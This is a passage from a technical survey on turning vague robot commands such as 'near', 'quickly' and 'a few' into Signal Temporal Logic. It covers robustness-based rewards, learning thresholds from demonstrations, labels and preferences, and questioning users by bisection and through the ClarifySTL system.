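Deadline slack is easier to calculate if the log contains only events with times. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distance from the event to the nearest end of the permitted interval. If a response must come 10 to 20 time units after a request made at time 5, the permitted interval runs from 15 to 25, and responses at times 16, 20 and 22 have margins of 1, 5 and 3. If the interval starts at zero, only the deadline counts, since no response can be too early. Measuring from both ends suits a command such as "come back in a little while", because a robot can disobey it by returning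 immediately.

Silvetti and colleagues prove a stability bound by a similar induction over the parts of a formula, but their bound adds the errors together, while the bound in the spatial theorem depends only on the largest shift. If the request and the response are each recorded with an error of 2 units, the margin in their setting can fall by 4.

### When the worst moment decides everything

Under a 1-metre limit, a robot that spends its whole wait at 0.9 metres scores 0.1, and so does one that waits at 0.2 metres but drifts out to 0.9 metres for one second. The scores match because the minimum depends only on the worst moment, but most people would say the second robot did a better job of staying near.

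In *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) replace the minimum in "always" with an arithmetic mean. This makes the optimisation easier, but a positive mean no longer guarantees that the behaviour satisfies the formula, so they add constraints to their controller to ensure that it does.

Mehdipour and colleagues preserve the sign. If all scores are positive, they add 1 to each, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. If any score in an "always" is zero or negative, they average the negative scores and count the positive ones as zero. The table compares the methods for a wait with just two recorded moments, with margins already scaled:

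| Margins | Minimum | Arithmetic mean | Mehdipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| −0.2 and 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the arithmetic mean gives a passing score to a robot that left the permitted area, but the method of Mehdipour and colleagues doesn't. Their "eventually" operator also averages the positive scores over its window, so a robot that arrives early and could begin its wait at many moments scores higher than one that arrives at the last second.

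For a vague command, however, an average doesn't show how far the threshold can tighten. The middle row scores 0.41, but the behaviour fails once the threshold tightens by more than 0.1. A system that must determine which sharpenings a behaviour satisfies should keep the minimum, and use an average only to choose between behaviours that pass.

### What happens when a robot maximises its margin

In reinforcement learning, robustness looks like a ready-made reward, since it tells a failing robot whether it is getting closer to success. For "near", though, maximising it distorts the command. The margin d − distance is largest when the distance is zero, so the robot learns to press up against the charger. Moreover, d has no influence on this result. Changing it from 1 metre to 3 adds 2 to the score of every drive and leaves the order of the drives unchanged. However carefully somebody chose the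 threshold, the robot learns "as near as possible", which isn't even a vague command. (With several predicates the thresholds matter again, because they affect which margin is the smallest.)

"Quickly" has the same problem. If the reward is the robot's speed minus a minimum speed, the robot learns to drive as fast as it can, and if the reward is the time left before the deadline, the robot learns to arrive as early as it can.

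A pass-or-fail reward has the opposite defect. Every distance up to 1 metre gets the same reward, so any penalty for driving makes the robot stop at exactly 1 metre. If the sensor reads 2 centimetres too low, or the user's idea of "near" is slightly stricter, the robot ends up outside the limit.

Conditional commands can distort the score in another way. "If the battery is below 20 percent, wait near the charger" is true whenever the battery is above 20 percent. In the logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", and an "or" statement gets the larger of its two parts' scores. A robot with a battery at 60 percent is 40 points above the threshold, so it scores at least 40 wherever it is. It can raise its score by saving power without ever going near the charger, which may or may not be what the user wanted.

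The score is also hard to learn from in practice. The charger formula allows up to 30 seconds for the wait to start and 10 more for the wait itself, so the robot may not know its final score for 40 seconds. That score depends on a single distance, so the robot earns nothing for improving its position at any other moment.

Researchers have worked on deriving rewards from STL for at least a decade. *TGPO* (2025), which presents a method for optimising policies on STL tasks, cites a 2016 paper by Aksaray, Jones and colleagues on learning to satisfy STL formulas robustly. Bozkurt and colleagues cite later attempts, including shaped rewards, robustness scores designed for learning and policies that tolerate delays. The guarantee that Bozkurt and colleagues give covers whether the formula is satisfied, but not the size of the margin.

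*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines STL with reward machines, which are state diagrams that track a task's progress. For the charger command, such a machine could reward the approach and the wait separately. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases its reward on a spatiotemporal tube, a region of permitted states that changes over time. Both methods help a robot learn to satisfy a formula, but they don't establish whether the formula's thresholds suit the command.

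Designers can also leave the margin out of the reward. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a monitor running alongside the controller evaluates robustness with conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error bounds on predictions. A monitor can require only that the margin stay above a fixed allowance, so it gives the robot no reason to move closer to the charger.

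### Bands and caps

One repair is to give "near" a lower limit as well as an upper one. A robot that shouldn't block the socket might have to stay between 0.3 and 1.0 metres from it:

(distance − 0.3 ≥ 0) and (1.0 − distance ≥ 0)

The margin is now the smaller of the distances to the two limits. It is largest in the middle of the band, at 0.65 metres, so the thresholds determine where the robot stops.

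Another is to cap the margin that earns a reward, so that the robot receives min(ρ, m) for some cap m. With d at 1 metre and a cap of 0.3, every distance up to 0.7 metres earns the same. The table shows the reward for a robot that waits at a constant distance:

| Distance | Plain margin | Pass or fail | Band from 0.3 to 1.0 m | Margin capped at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
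| 0.3 m | 0.70 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 m | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 m | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 m | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 m | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The cap fits a vague word well because the threshold-shift theorem can be used to calculate its size. If reasonable limits for "near" run from 0.7 to 1.3 metres, d is set at the midpoint, 1.0, and the cap at 0.3. The robot then earns the full reward exactly when its wait counts as near under all of those limits. Once it has the full reward, other considerations can determine its behaviour. If each metre of driving carries a penalty smaller than the reward for the metre of margin it gains, the robot approaches to 0.7 metres and stops.

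The band adds a preference the user never expressed, since "near" doesn't imply that 0.65 metres is better than 0.6. Its lower limit also needs a justification beyond the word "near". Capping the band's margin at 0.2 removes most of the false precision, because every distance from 0.5 to 0.8 metres then gets the full reward.

### Counting cups

"A few" needs a band from the start. Let n be a count signal, the number of cups the robot has delivered so far, and suppose that "a few" means three to five. The obvious formula says that n is eventually between 3 and 5, but a robot on its way to delivering twenty cups satisfies it as soon as the third one arrives. The count has to stay in the band:

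F[0,T] G[0,w] ((n − 3 ≥ 0) and (5 − n ≥ 0))

If w is long enough to show that the deliveries have stopped, the margin depends on the final count. Three cups and five cups both satisfy the formula with a margin of zero, because n − 3 is zero at three and 5 − n is zero at five. Only four cups have a positive margin, so a robot that maximises robustness will always bring four.

Placing the limits between whole numbers, at 2.5 and 5.5, makes every permitted count positive:

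| Cups delivered | Limits 3 and 5 | Limits 2.5 and 5.5 | Limits 2.5 and 5.5, capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Sharpenings of "a few" differ by whole cups, so a margin of 0.5 adds nothing to the verdict. Four cups have a margin of 1.5, which is more than one cup, so they satisfy "two to four" and "four to six" as well as "three to five". That is a reason to bring four if the user's limits are in doubt. If the limits are settled, the capped version is better because it lets the robot bring three, four or five, whichever is most convenient.

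## Can thresholds be learned from demonstrations and judgements?

A robustness margin measures how far a behaviour is from a limit that somebody else has chosen. A user who can't say how many metres "near" covers can still park the robot where she wants it, or judge whether it stopped near enough. Several research groups compute thresholds from such demonstrations and judgements. How tightly these confine a threshold depends largely on whether they include behaviour the user rejected.

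### Formulas with unknown numbers

Parametric STL is STL in which some thresholds or time bounds are unknown. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* to find formulas that fit recorded signals, though somebody still has to write the formula's shape. One of their examples has the same shape as the charger formula, F[0,T] G[0,w] (d − distance to c ≥ 0), with T, w and d all unknown.

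Raising d can only make the formula easier to satisfy, since the sharpenings of "near" run in order from strict to lax. Raising T can also only make it easier, and raising w can only make it harder. This one-way effect of each unknown is called monotonicity. The values that make the formula true of a recording form its fitting set, which Asarin and colleagues call the validity domain. The fitting set for several recordings is the overlap of their separate sets.

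In the earlier once-a-second recording, the robot approached from 4.0 metres to 0.7 and then drifted back out to 1.4. The table gives the smallest d that fits this drive for each deadline and length of wait. Every larger d also fits, by monotonicity.

| Deadline T | w = 1 s | w = 2 s | w = 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 s | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 4 s | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.9 m |
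| 5 s | 0.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.9 m |

If a user demonstrates "go quickly and wait near the charger" once, the drive fits a strict "near" with a relaxed "quickly", or the reverse. The demonstration therefore gives a list of possible trade-offs between the two words, but no separate value for either.

When d is the only unknown, a single robustness calculation finds the edge of the fitting set. For several unknowns, Asarin and colleagues use a generalised binary search. If one combination of values fits, every looser combination also fits, and if one fails, every stricter one also fails. Each test therefore decides a whole region, and the search next tests a point in the region still undecided. The team also tried an exact calculation on a formula with three unknowns. It took 84 seconds for a signal with 16 samples and exceeded the ten-minute limit with 32, while the search could handle 1,024. Bakhirkin,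 Ferrere and Maler (2018) later computed the set by working through the parts of the formula, much as one computes robustness, in *Efficient parametric identification for STL*.

### Three accepted stops and one rejected

Suppose the user watches the robot wait three times and accepts each wait. The robot's greatest distance from the charger during each wait was 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 metres respectively. Any threshold d of 0.9 metres or more fits these judgements, even 20 metres, because accepted waits set no upper limit on d.

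Asarin and colleagues note that their method learns only from positive examples, since nobody supplies recordings of what can't happen, and that the natural choice is then the tightest formula that fits. Here that formula sets d to 0.9 metres. This choice assumes that at least one stop was at the edge of what the user would accept. If her stops were spread evenly between zero and her limit, the furthest of three would on average be at three quarters of the limit, so 0.9 metres would suggest a limit of about 1.2 metres. A person showing a robot what "near" means also probably picks clear cases over borderline ones.

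The same paper also raises the argument that values deep inside the fitting set give more robust satisfaction than tight fits. For "near", this advice is useless without a rejected stop, because the margin keeps growing with d and the set has no deepest point.

Suppose the user rejects a wait at 1.4 metres. The values of d that fit now run from 0.9 up to, but not including, 1.4. The widest-margin choice is the midpoint, 1.15 metres, which is 0.25 metres from the nearest stop on either side. *Guided by Stars* (2025) uses this idea to repair formulas that fail to separate one class of recordings from the others. With d at 1.5 metres, for example, the furthest accepted stop has a margin of 0.6 and the rejected stop has a margin of 0.1, so the formula wrongly accepts the rejected stop too. The midpoint of the two margins is 0.35, and lowering d by that amount gives 1.15. The four stops support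 1.0 or 1.3 metres just as well, but the midpoint tolerates the largest error in either direction.

For "don't park near the charger", the missing limit is the lower one instead. Accepted stops at 1.8 and 2.5 metres show that d is below 1.8 metres, but d could still be zero.

Knowing how other people use a word can make up for the lack of a rejected example. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that people's thresholds for "near" follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Discarding every threshold below 0.9 metres leaves an average of 1.10 metres. Using the rejected stop to discard thresholds of 1.4 metres and above as well lowers the average only to 1.09 metres. The bell curve is still an assumption, but a survey can check it, whereas the tightest fit depends on what one user was thinking when she parked.

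### When no threshold fits

A user may reject a wait at 1.1 metres on Monday and accept one at 1.2 metres on Thursday. No threshold fits these two judgements and the four earlier stops. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) describes a standard remedy for a related logic that has no numeric thresholds. The learner looks for the shortest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen share of the recordings.

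Setting that level to 20 percent allows one error in six judgements. Any d from 0.9 up to 1.1 metres or from 1.2 up to 1.4 metres then fits, while values between 1.1 and 1.2 produce two errors. The remedy treats inconsistent labels as noise, but for a vague word they may be sincere judgements of borderline cases. If so, neither range is correct.

Monotonicity is still useful with imperfect labels. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) applies it to the number of positive labels a formula classifies correctly. Raising d never lowers that number, but it may also make the formula accept more of the rejected stops.

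### Making up the missing rejections

Users find it easier to show a robot what to do than to show it a range of mistakes, so some systems generate the negative examples themselves.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns thresholds from demonstrations by combining a search program with reinforcement learning. The search program proposes a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the robot's earlier behaviour violates as often as possible. The robot then learns to maximise its reward while obeying the formula, and its new behaviour supplies counterexamples for the next round. In one simulated task, an agent had to stay away from red regions and avoid blue ones until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program learned distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, against true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08.

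These are good estimates, but the demonstrations came from a task with exact limits and from experts pursuing a known reward, who had reason to go close to those limits. Applied to the charger, with a small penalty for driving, the method would start with a d that was too large, find that the robot stopped as far out as d allowed, and lower d until it reached 0.9 metres. This is the tightest fit again, this time on the assumption that a user who wanted to save driving would have stopped at her limit. But this user also parked at 0.6 metres, which such a person wouldn't do.

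DialogueSTL, which Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL*, present, combines a sentence with one or two demonstrations and a few answers from the user. For "Turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", it works as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into verb phrases and connecting words, and small language models match these with predicates such as "the lamp is on" and with logical operators.
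2. It lists the parametric formulas that these pieces can form, nine in this case, using the method of *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019).
3. It asks whether the two jobs must happen in order. The answer "yes" eliminates six formulas.
4. It takes the numbers from the sentence or, if they aren't there, asks for them.
5. It picks a formula that the demonstration satisfies and the negative examples violate.

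The unfinished beginnings of the demonstration serve as negative examples, because the user wouldn't have gone on to fetch the cube if turning on the lamp had been enough. The remaining formula requires the lamp to be on within 15 seconds and the robot to have the cube within 10 seconds after that. Deep Q-learning then trains a policy for the task, using the formula's robustness as the reward and a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. In this example, the reward settled in fewer than 15,000 attempts, in a grid world with more than 8 billion possible states.

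The team tested twelve commands, each in 142 paraphrases. These are five of them:

| Command | Demonstrations | Average number of questions | Exact formula found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always don't run into walls | 2 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Pick up the purple cube | 1 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Go to location (7, 4) and pick up the green cube | 1 | 2.5 | 58% |
| Turn on the lamp or turn on the fire | 2 | 1.0 | 100% |
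| If gate is open, close it | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |

Mohammadinejad and colleagues report an average of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for DeepSTL, an earlier translator that learns from whole sentences. Their translator failed completely on both conditional commands in the test. They say one failed because no word in the sentence signals "always" or "and". The project began before the language models that followed GPT-3.5, and the team says preliminary evidence suggests these models translate well, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

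For vague words, the important limitation is in step 4. The demonstrations are used to choose between formulas, but never to set a number. When the system asked how soon the robot should pick up the purple cube, a program that had the correct formula answered 12 seconds. A real user who had said "quickly" might not be able to give a number.

The rule about unfinished beginnings also fails on a graded scale. Suppose the command is just "go near the charger" and the user demonstrates a drive that ends 0.6 metres away. The robot passes 0.9 metres on the way, so under the rule, a drive that ends there counts as a failure. But the user has accepted a stop at 0.9 metres, and drove on only because 0.6 was convenient.

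### Learning from labelled recordings

With enough labelled examples of desired and undesired behaviour, a program can learn the formula's shape as well as its numbers. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) defines the problem as learning a formula from recordings labelled 1 for desired behaviour and −1 for undesired. The product of the label Y and the robustness ρ is positive when the formula and label agree. According to *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026), any function that never increases as this product grows can serve as the loss, the quantity the learner tries to minimise.

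The choice of loss affects the threshold. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Yρ)). Minimising it over the four stops, with distances in metres, gives a d of about 2 metres, so the formula accepts the stop that the user rejected. This happens because the loss keeps falling as margins grow, and a larger d increases the margins of three stops and reduces the margin of only one. With the same distances in centimetres, d is 1.15 metres. A programmer who uses this loss therefore has to choose the scale of the signals carefully.

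A learned number also needn't match what anybody means by a word. Wang and colleagues list formulas that different programs learned for a set of naval recordings. Three of the formulas limit the same signal to values below 25.89, 30.85 and 38.6, each over a different time window. A classifier only has to separate the recordings it was trained on, and many formulas can do that.

Correct classification also doesn't ensure that the formulas hold. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a program can assign recordings to the right class even when they violate formulas their class should satisfy. They therefore learn the formulas first, then keep the structure and time windows fixed and adjust the thresholds until the required formulas hold by a small positive margin. In the charger example, a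 target margin of 0.1 metres for the furthest accepted stop would give a d of 1.0 metre, which is the tightest fit plus that margin.

Conformal prediction, a method for putting error bounds on predictions, can mark individual stops as uncertain. It tests the formula on labelled recordings that the learner hasn't used and computes a tolerance from the errors. If d is 1.15 metres and the tolerance is 0.1, stops between 1.05 and 1.25 metres get both labels, "near" and "not near". This range differs from a borderline zone because its width depends on how often the formula's results differed from the labels. The method guarantees that the label or labels given to a stop will include the true one with, say, 90 percent probability, but a real borderline case may have no true label.

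### What comparisons can teach

Many people find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to judge each one. But comparisons between distances provide no evidence about d, the distance at which "near" ends, however many pairs of stops a user compares. Changing d shifts every margin equally, so it doesn't change their order.

Comparisons are informative about the importance of different requirements. Weighted STL multiplies the robustness of each part of a formula by a positive weight, so the score of "A and B" becomes the smaller of w₁ · ρ(A) and w₂ · ρ(B). Suppose the robot must wait near the charger and keep clear of a doorway:

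| Wait | Margin for "near" | Margin for the doorway | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A. If the user prefers A, the learner can reproduce her choice by halving the weight on "near", because the score is a minimum and a smaller weight makes a requirement more likely to decide it. No positive weight can make a negative margin positive, so wait C always ranks last. Changing the weights also doesn't change the threshold that someone set for "near".

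Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the method on eight people. Each person compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing, and every drive obeyed the traffic rules. The learned weights predicted 77.0 percent of the held-back choices at the stop sign and 91.4 percent at the crossing. Two standard preference learners that don't use weighted formulas did almost as well, predicting 75.7 and 76.7 percent at the stop sign and 88.4 and 88.7 percent at the crossing.

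The methods differed in safety when Karagulle and colleagues trained them on one participant's choices and then tested them on pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. The standard methods preferred the legal drive in only 40 and 31 percent of cases, while weighted STL always preferred it, as its construction guarantees. For the stop sign, participants answered every question twice, and every method was worse at predicting new choices for people whose answers were less consistent. The team reports that comparing even fifty pairs could be overwhelming.

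Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, improved the method's search for weights by turning it into a problem that a standard optimiser can solve. In a simulated navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one of them produced a different path. They also learned weights from the Formula 1 races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and used them to rank the cars in the 2025 race. The weights put 85.3 percent of pairs in the right order when cars that failed to start or finish were included. When they left lap times out of the formula, the score rose to 90.2 percent on the old races but fell to 64.74 percent on the new one, so good weights can't make up for a missing requirement.

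The researchers chose the thresholds in the racing formula, and some hardly restrict anything. One requires a starting position of 20th or better in a field of twenty cars. Such lenient thresholds do no harm in a ranking, where only the order of the scores matters. For a robot told to wait near a charger, the equivalent would be setting d to the length of the room and relying on the weights to bring the robot closer.

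### Another room, another user, another speed

The range from 0.9 to 1.4 metres came from one user in one room, and every method so far would apply it unchanged in a warehouse.

Wang and colleagues' work on covariate shift addresses part of this problem. Under covariate shift, the robot meets different situations after training, but the rule for labelling them stays the same. For instance, if all the training stops were closer than 0.9 metres or further than 1.4, and the furniture in a new room makes the robot stop at 1.2, the old data don't show whether that counts as near. The team refits the formula with a small set of labelled recordings from the new setting, giving more weight to the recordings most typical of that setting. In tests on naval recordings and a simulated robot that places blocks in a basket, formulas learned from the original data alone performed worse in the new setting,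 and refitting reduced the drop in performance.

But the assumption about labels fails when the word's meaning changes with the setting. A user may reject 1.4 metres in a living room and accept it in a warehouse. Pooling the labels would produce contradictions or a compromise that suits neither place.

Cho and colleagues tested their learned formulas in new simulated settings, including a workspace 1.5 times as large. Their method broke the true rules less often than the alternatives, but its violation rate was 63.3 percent on one task, fitting a peg into a steeply tilted hole. Most of these violations were tiny, and the team attributes them partly to the reinforcement learning. The true rules used the same distances in the larger workspace as in the original. People's limits for "near" might grow with the workspace, in which case even a perfectly learned number would be wrong.

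A formula can allow for this by making the threshold depend on the context. Asarin and colleagues point out that their exact method also works when the unknown is a coefficient of a measured quantity. If L is the length of the room, the threshold d becomes k · L. In a room 8 metres long, the four stops put k between 0.1125 and 0.175. In a hall 40 metres long, the limit for "near" would therefore be between 4.5 and 7 metres. If the limit doesn't depend on the room, it is still between 0.9 and 1.4 metres in the hall.

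One judgement in the hall can decide between a fixed d and strict proportion. If the user accepts a stop at 3 metres there, d can't be fixed, and if she rejects it, the limit can't be strictly proportional. A more flexible rule, d = a + k · L, covers cases in between. If she accepts 3 metres in the hall and rejects 4, k must lie between 0.05 and about 0.097, so the limit grows by 5 to 10 centimetres for each extra metre of room. Raising a or k only makes "near" easier to satisfy, so the boundary search still works. But each quantity added to the rule brings another unknown, and the user has to judge stops in settings where that quantity differs.

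Speed can affect the threshold in the same way. Suppose a user doesn't mind a robot passing 0.5 metres from her at 0.2 metres per second, but complains about "driving near people" when it passes 0.8 metres from her at 1.0 metre per second. No fixed distance fits both judgements, and a learner that records only distance would treat the conflict as noise. If the limit is d + τ · speed, with τ in seconds, any τ above 0.375 can fit both judgements, given a suitable d. Some apparent inconsistency in the use of a vague word may therefore disappear once the learner records the relevant quantity.

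Choosing what to measure can also make a fixed number transfer better. In the peg task, Cho and colleagues measured positions relative to the hole instead of the room. They trained with simulated holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and a real robot arm later inserted the peg at −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after about four hours of further practice for each angle. For the charger, if the user cares about plugging in, the equivalent might be to measure how much cable is left over when the robot stops. A limit on leftover cable would be the same in a living room and a warehouse.

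Learning how users differ requires data from each of them, and one person rarely supplies much. For a new user, the bell curve of other people's thresholds is a reasonable starting point, which her own judgements gradually override. If she accepts a stop at 1.3 metres as "near", every threshold below that is ruled out, and the average of the rest rises to about 1.39 metres. That is a large change to base on one judgement, and it would be a mistake if she accepted the stop only because a chair was in the way.

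## Can a system obtain a threshold by asking the user?

A system can choose what evidence it gets about a threshold by asking the user questions. If it only waits for her to accept or reject the places where the robot stops, it may still not know the upper limit of "near" after she has accepted many of them. When she says "wait near the charger", the system can ask how many metres she means, park the robot somewhere and ask whether that is near, or propose a limit of 1 metre and let her correct it.

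### Numbers, cases and defaults

Asking for a number gives the shortest dialogue, because the answer goes straight into the formula. *ViSpec* (2015) presents a graphical tool for writing requirements, in which users fill in the blanks of an English sentence. For a requirement with the same shape as the charger formula, they fill in the earliest and latest times at which a signal may become true and how long it must then stay true. The tool's designers expect many users to find such time bounds hard to define. "Near" may be harder still, since the user chose a word that let her avoid giving a number. She will probably name a round number. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) mentions rounding and anchoring (being pulled towards a figure already in view) as risks when people give repeated ratings from 0 to 100, although its experiments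 used simulated respondents.

Asking whether a particular position counts as "near" only requires the user to apply the word, which they already know how to do. This takes more questions than asking for the threshold directly, and for each one the robot must drive to a position or at least show the user a picture. The user may also judge something other than distance, for instance if the robot has stopped in a doorway.

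Offering a default also takes little effort, but it gives the weakest evidence of the three, because a user who accepts 1 metre has shown only that she finds 1 metre tolerable.

### Five yes-or-no questions

Suppose the user calls 0.3 metres near and 3.0 metres not near, and has a consistent threshold somewhere between. The system uses bisection, parking the robot in the middle of the remaining range each time and asking "Is this near?" The table shows the questions for a user whose threshold is 1.10 metres.

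| Question | Distance shown | Answer | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 m | no | 0.30 to 1.65 m | 1.35 m |
| 2 | 0.98 m | yes | 0.98 to 1.65 m | 0.68 m |
| 3 | 1.31 m | no | 0.98 to 1.31 m | 0.34 m |
| 4 | 1.14 m | no | 0.98 to 1.14 m | 0.17 m |
| 5 | 1.06 m | yes | 1.06 to 1.14 m | 0.08 m |

After n questions the remaining interval is 2.7 / 2ⁿ metres wide, so five questions locate any consistent threshold in the range to within 0.1 metres. If all five answers are the same, the threshold may lie outside the range, and the system should check the end points.

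A system can ask fewer questions if it knows how other people use the word. Suppose thresholds follow the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The system can ask first about 1.0 metre, then choose each later distance to split the remaining probability in half. For three quarters of users, three questions narrow the threshold to an interval less than 0.1 metres wide. Users with unusually strict or lax thresholds need more questions.

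Case questions can also determine a formula's structure. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner for a temporal logic without numeric thresholds. The learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the answers so far, picks two that classify some run of the robot differently, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. In one example, the robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The learner found this formula after 16 labelled runs with a verbal hint from a simulated user, and after 20 without the hint. When it compared all the candidates, it found all 36 target formulas, with an average of fewer than seven questions per formula in addition to ten initial runs.

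A threshold search works the same way. The user's judgement of a stop at 1.05 metres separates a limit of 1.0 from a limit of 1.1. Another stop could separate 1.04 from 1.05, but the user may have no settled answer at that precision. Roy and Huang assume that the user knows the target, and their simulated user never hesitates. Their method still requires less of the user than an earlier STL learner by Linard and Tůmová. In that system, the teacher must also assess proposed formulas and supply counterexamples, and someone who could do that would have little need for the help.

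### When the answers waver

The last questions in a bisection fall close to the threshold, where a vague word has its borderline cases. Suppose the user's threshold varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with a mean of 1.10 metres and a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. She will say "no" at 1.65 metres almost every time, but she will say "no" at 1.14 metres only about 67 percent of the time and "yes" at 1.06 metres about 66 percent of the time. The chance that she gives all five answers in the table is 39 percent.

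An early mistake does the most damage. About one time in ten she says "no" at 0.98 metres, and the search then discards everything beyond that distance. It usually finishes between 0.89 and 0.98 metres, and later answers can't restore the distances it discarded.

The system can repeat each question and take the majority answer, a strategy that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses as its benchmark. Asking the user three times at 1.14 metres raises the chance of a "no" from 67 to 74 percent, a small gain for two extra drives. At 1.10 metres she is equally likely to say yes or no, so repetition never helps. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a user who remembers her last answer will probably repeat it, which makes her look consistent and gives the system no new information. Spreading the questions over several days would help, if she is willing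 to keep answering them.

In probabilistic questioning, the system keeps a weight for every possible threshold instead of discarding any. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a scheme by Horstein that always asks at the median of those weights. Suppose the system assumes each answer is 80 percent likely to be correct and starts with equal weights from 0.3 to 3.0 metres. After a "no" at 1.65 metres, the lower half of the range holds 0.8 of the weight. The system next asks at the new median, 1.14 metres, whereas plain bisection would ask at 0.98. If the first answer was wrong, later answers can shift the weight back.

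But a constant 80 percent doesn't describe "near", since the user is almost perfectly reliable at 3 metres but equally likely to say yes or no at her borderline. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study searches where the probability of each answer changes along the scale. The aim is to find a point where the probability of one answer is close enough to a chosen target, which they compare to finding the LD50 in toxicology, the dose that kills half of a population. This suits a vague word because it doesn't assume a hidden correct threshold. For this user, the search approaches 1.10 metres if the target is one half, and 0.97 metres, where she would call the robot near nine times out of ten, if the target is 0.9.

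A system has to ask more questions when the user's answers are unreliable. There are 27 ten-centimetre steps between 0.3 and 3.0 metres. If each answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, the leading term of Gretta and Price's formula gives about 17 questions, compared with five for a perfectly consistent user. Few people will answer 17 questions about where to park a vacuum cleaner. Gretta and Price's refined algorithm beat simple repetition in experiments with at least 1,000 possible positions, so its advantage may not carry over to 27.

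### How ClarifySTL asks

Fang and colleagues describe how ClarifySTL, the questioning system mentioned earlier, works:

1. A small language model, which the team trained for the purpose, labels the requirement as complete or as vague in one of three ways.
2. If it is vague, GPT-4o receives the requirement and the type of vagueness, and writes a question.
3. The user answers, and GPT-4o rewrites the requirement to include the answer.
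4. The detector checks the new version, and the questions continue until it finds nothing missing.
5. A second detector looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, GPT-4o writes several candidate formulas, translates each back into English, compares the results and asks the user about the point where they differ.
6. The system rewrites and rechecks again, and another trained model produces the formula.

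The user can reply that nothing is missing, and the system then leaves the requirement unchanged. If her answer doesn't supply the information, the system asks her to restate what she means. It would presumably ask again if she answered "just near, I don't mind exactly".

The team built a dataset, AmbiEval, to train and test the detectors. They took precise requirements from two existing collections, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, and had GPT-4o delete parts of them or make parts vague. The table lists the three types of vagueness with the team's examples.

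| Type | Precise version | Blurred version |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | [0, 10] time units | within the next period of time |
| Numerical | speed exceeds 50 | speed is high |
| Conditional logic | if speed > 50 then brake activates | speed > 50, brake activates |

"Speed is high" is vague in the sense used here. Deleting a time limit makes a requirement underspecified. The last row lacks a connecting word, which has nothing to do with borderline cases. AmbiEval contains 6,000 examples for vagueness, 600 of them for testing, and 3,200 for ambiguity.

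### Did the questions help?

On the AmbiEval test set, the vagueness detector was right 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for three computer science students with some training in STL and 67.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model tested. The detector was trained on 5,400 examples made in the same way as the test, while the general models were given three examples each, so part of its lead comes from having learned how GPT-4o makes a sentence vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind current models.

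The main results are for formula accuracy, the share of symbols in the reference formula that the system reproduces in the right position. KGST, in the last row, is the strongest earlier translator and asks no questions.

| System | DeepSTL, no questions | DeepSTL, questions | STL-DivEn, no questions | STL-DivEn, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
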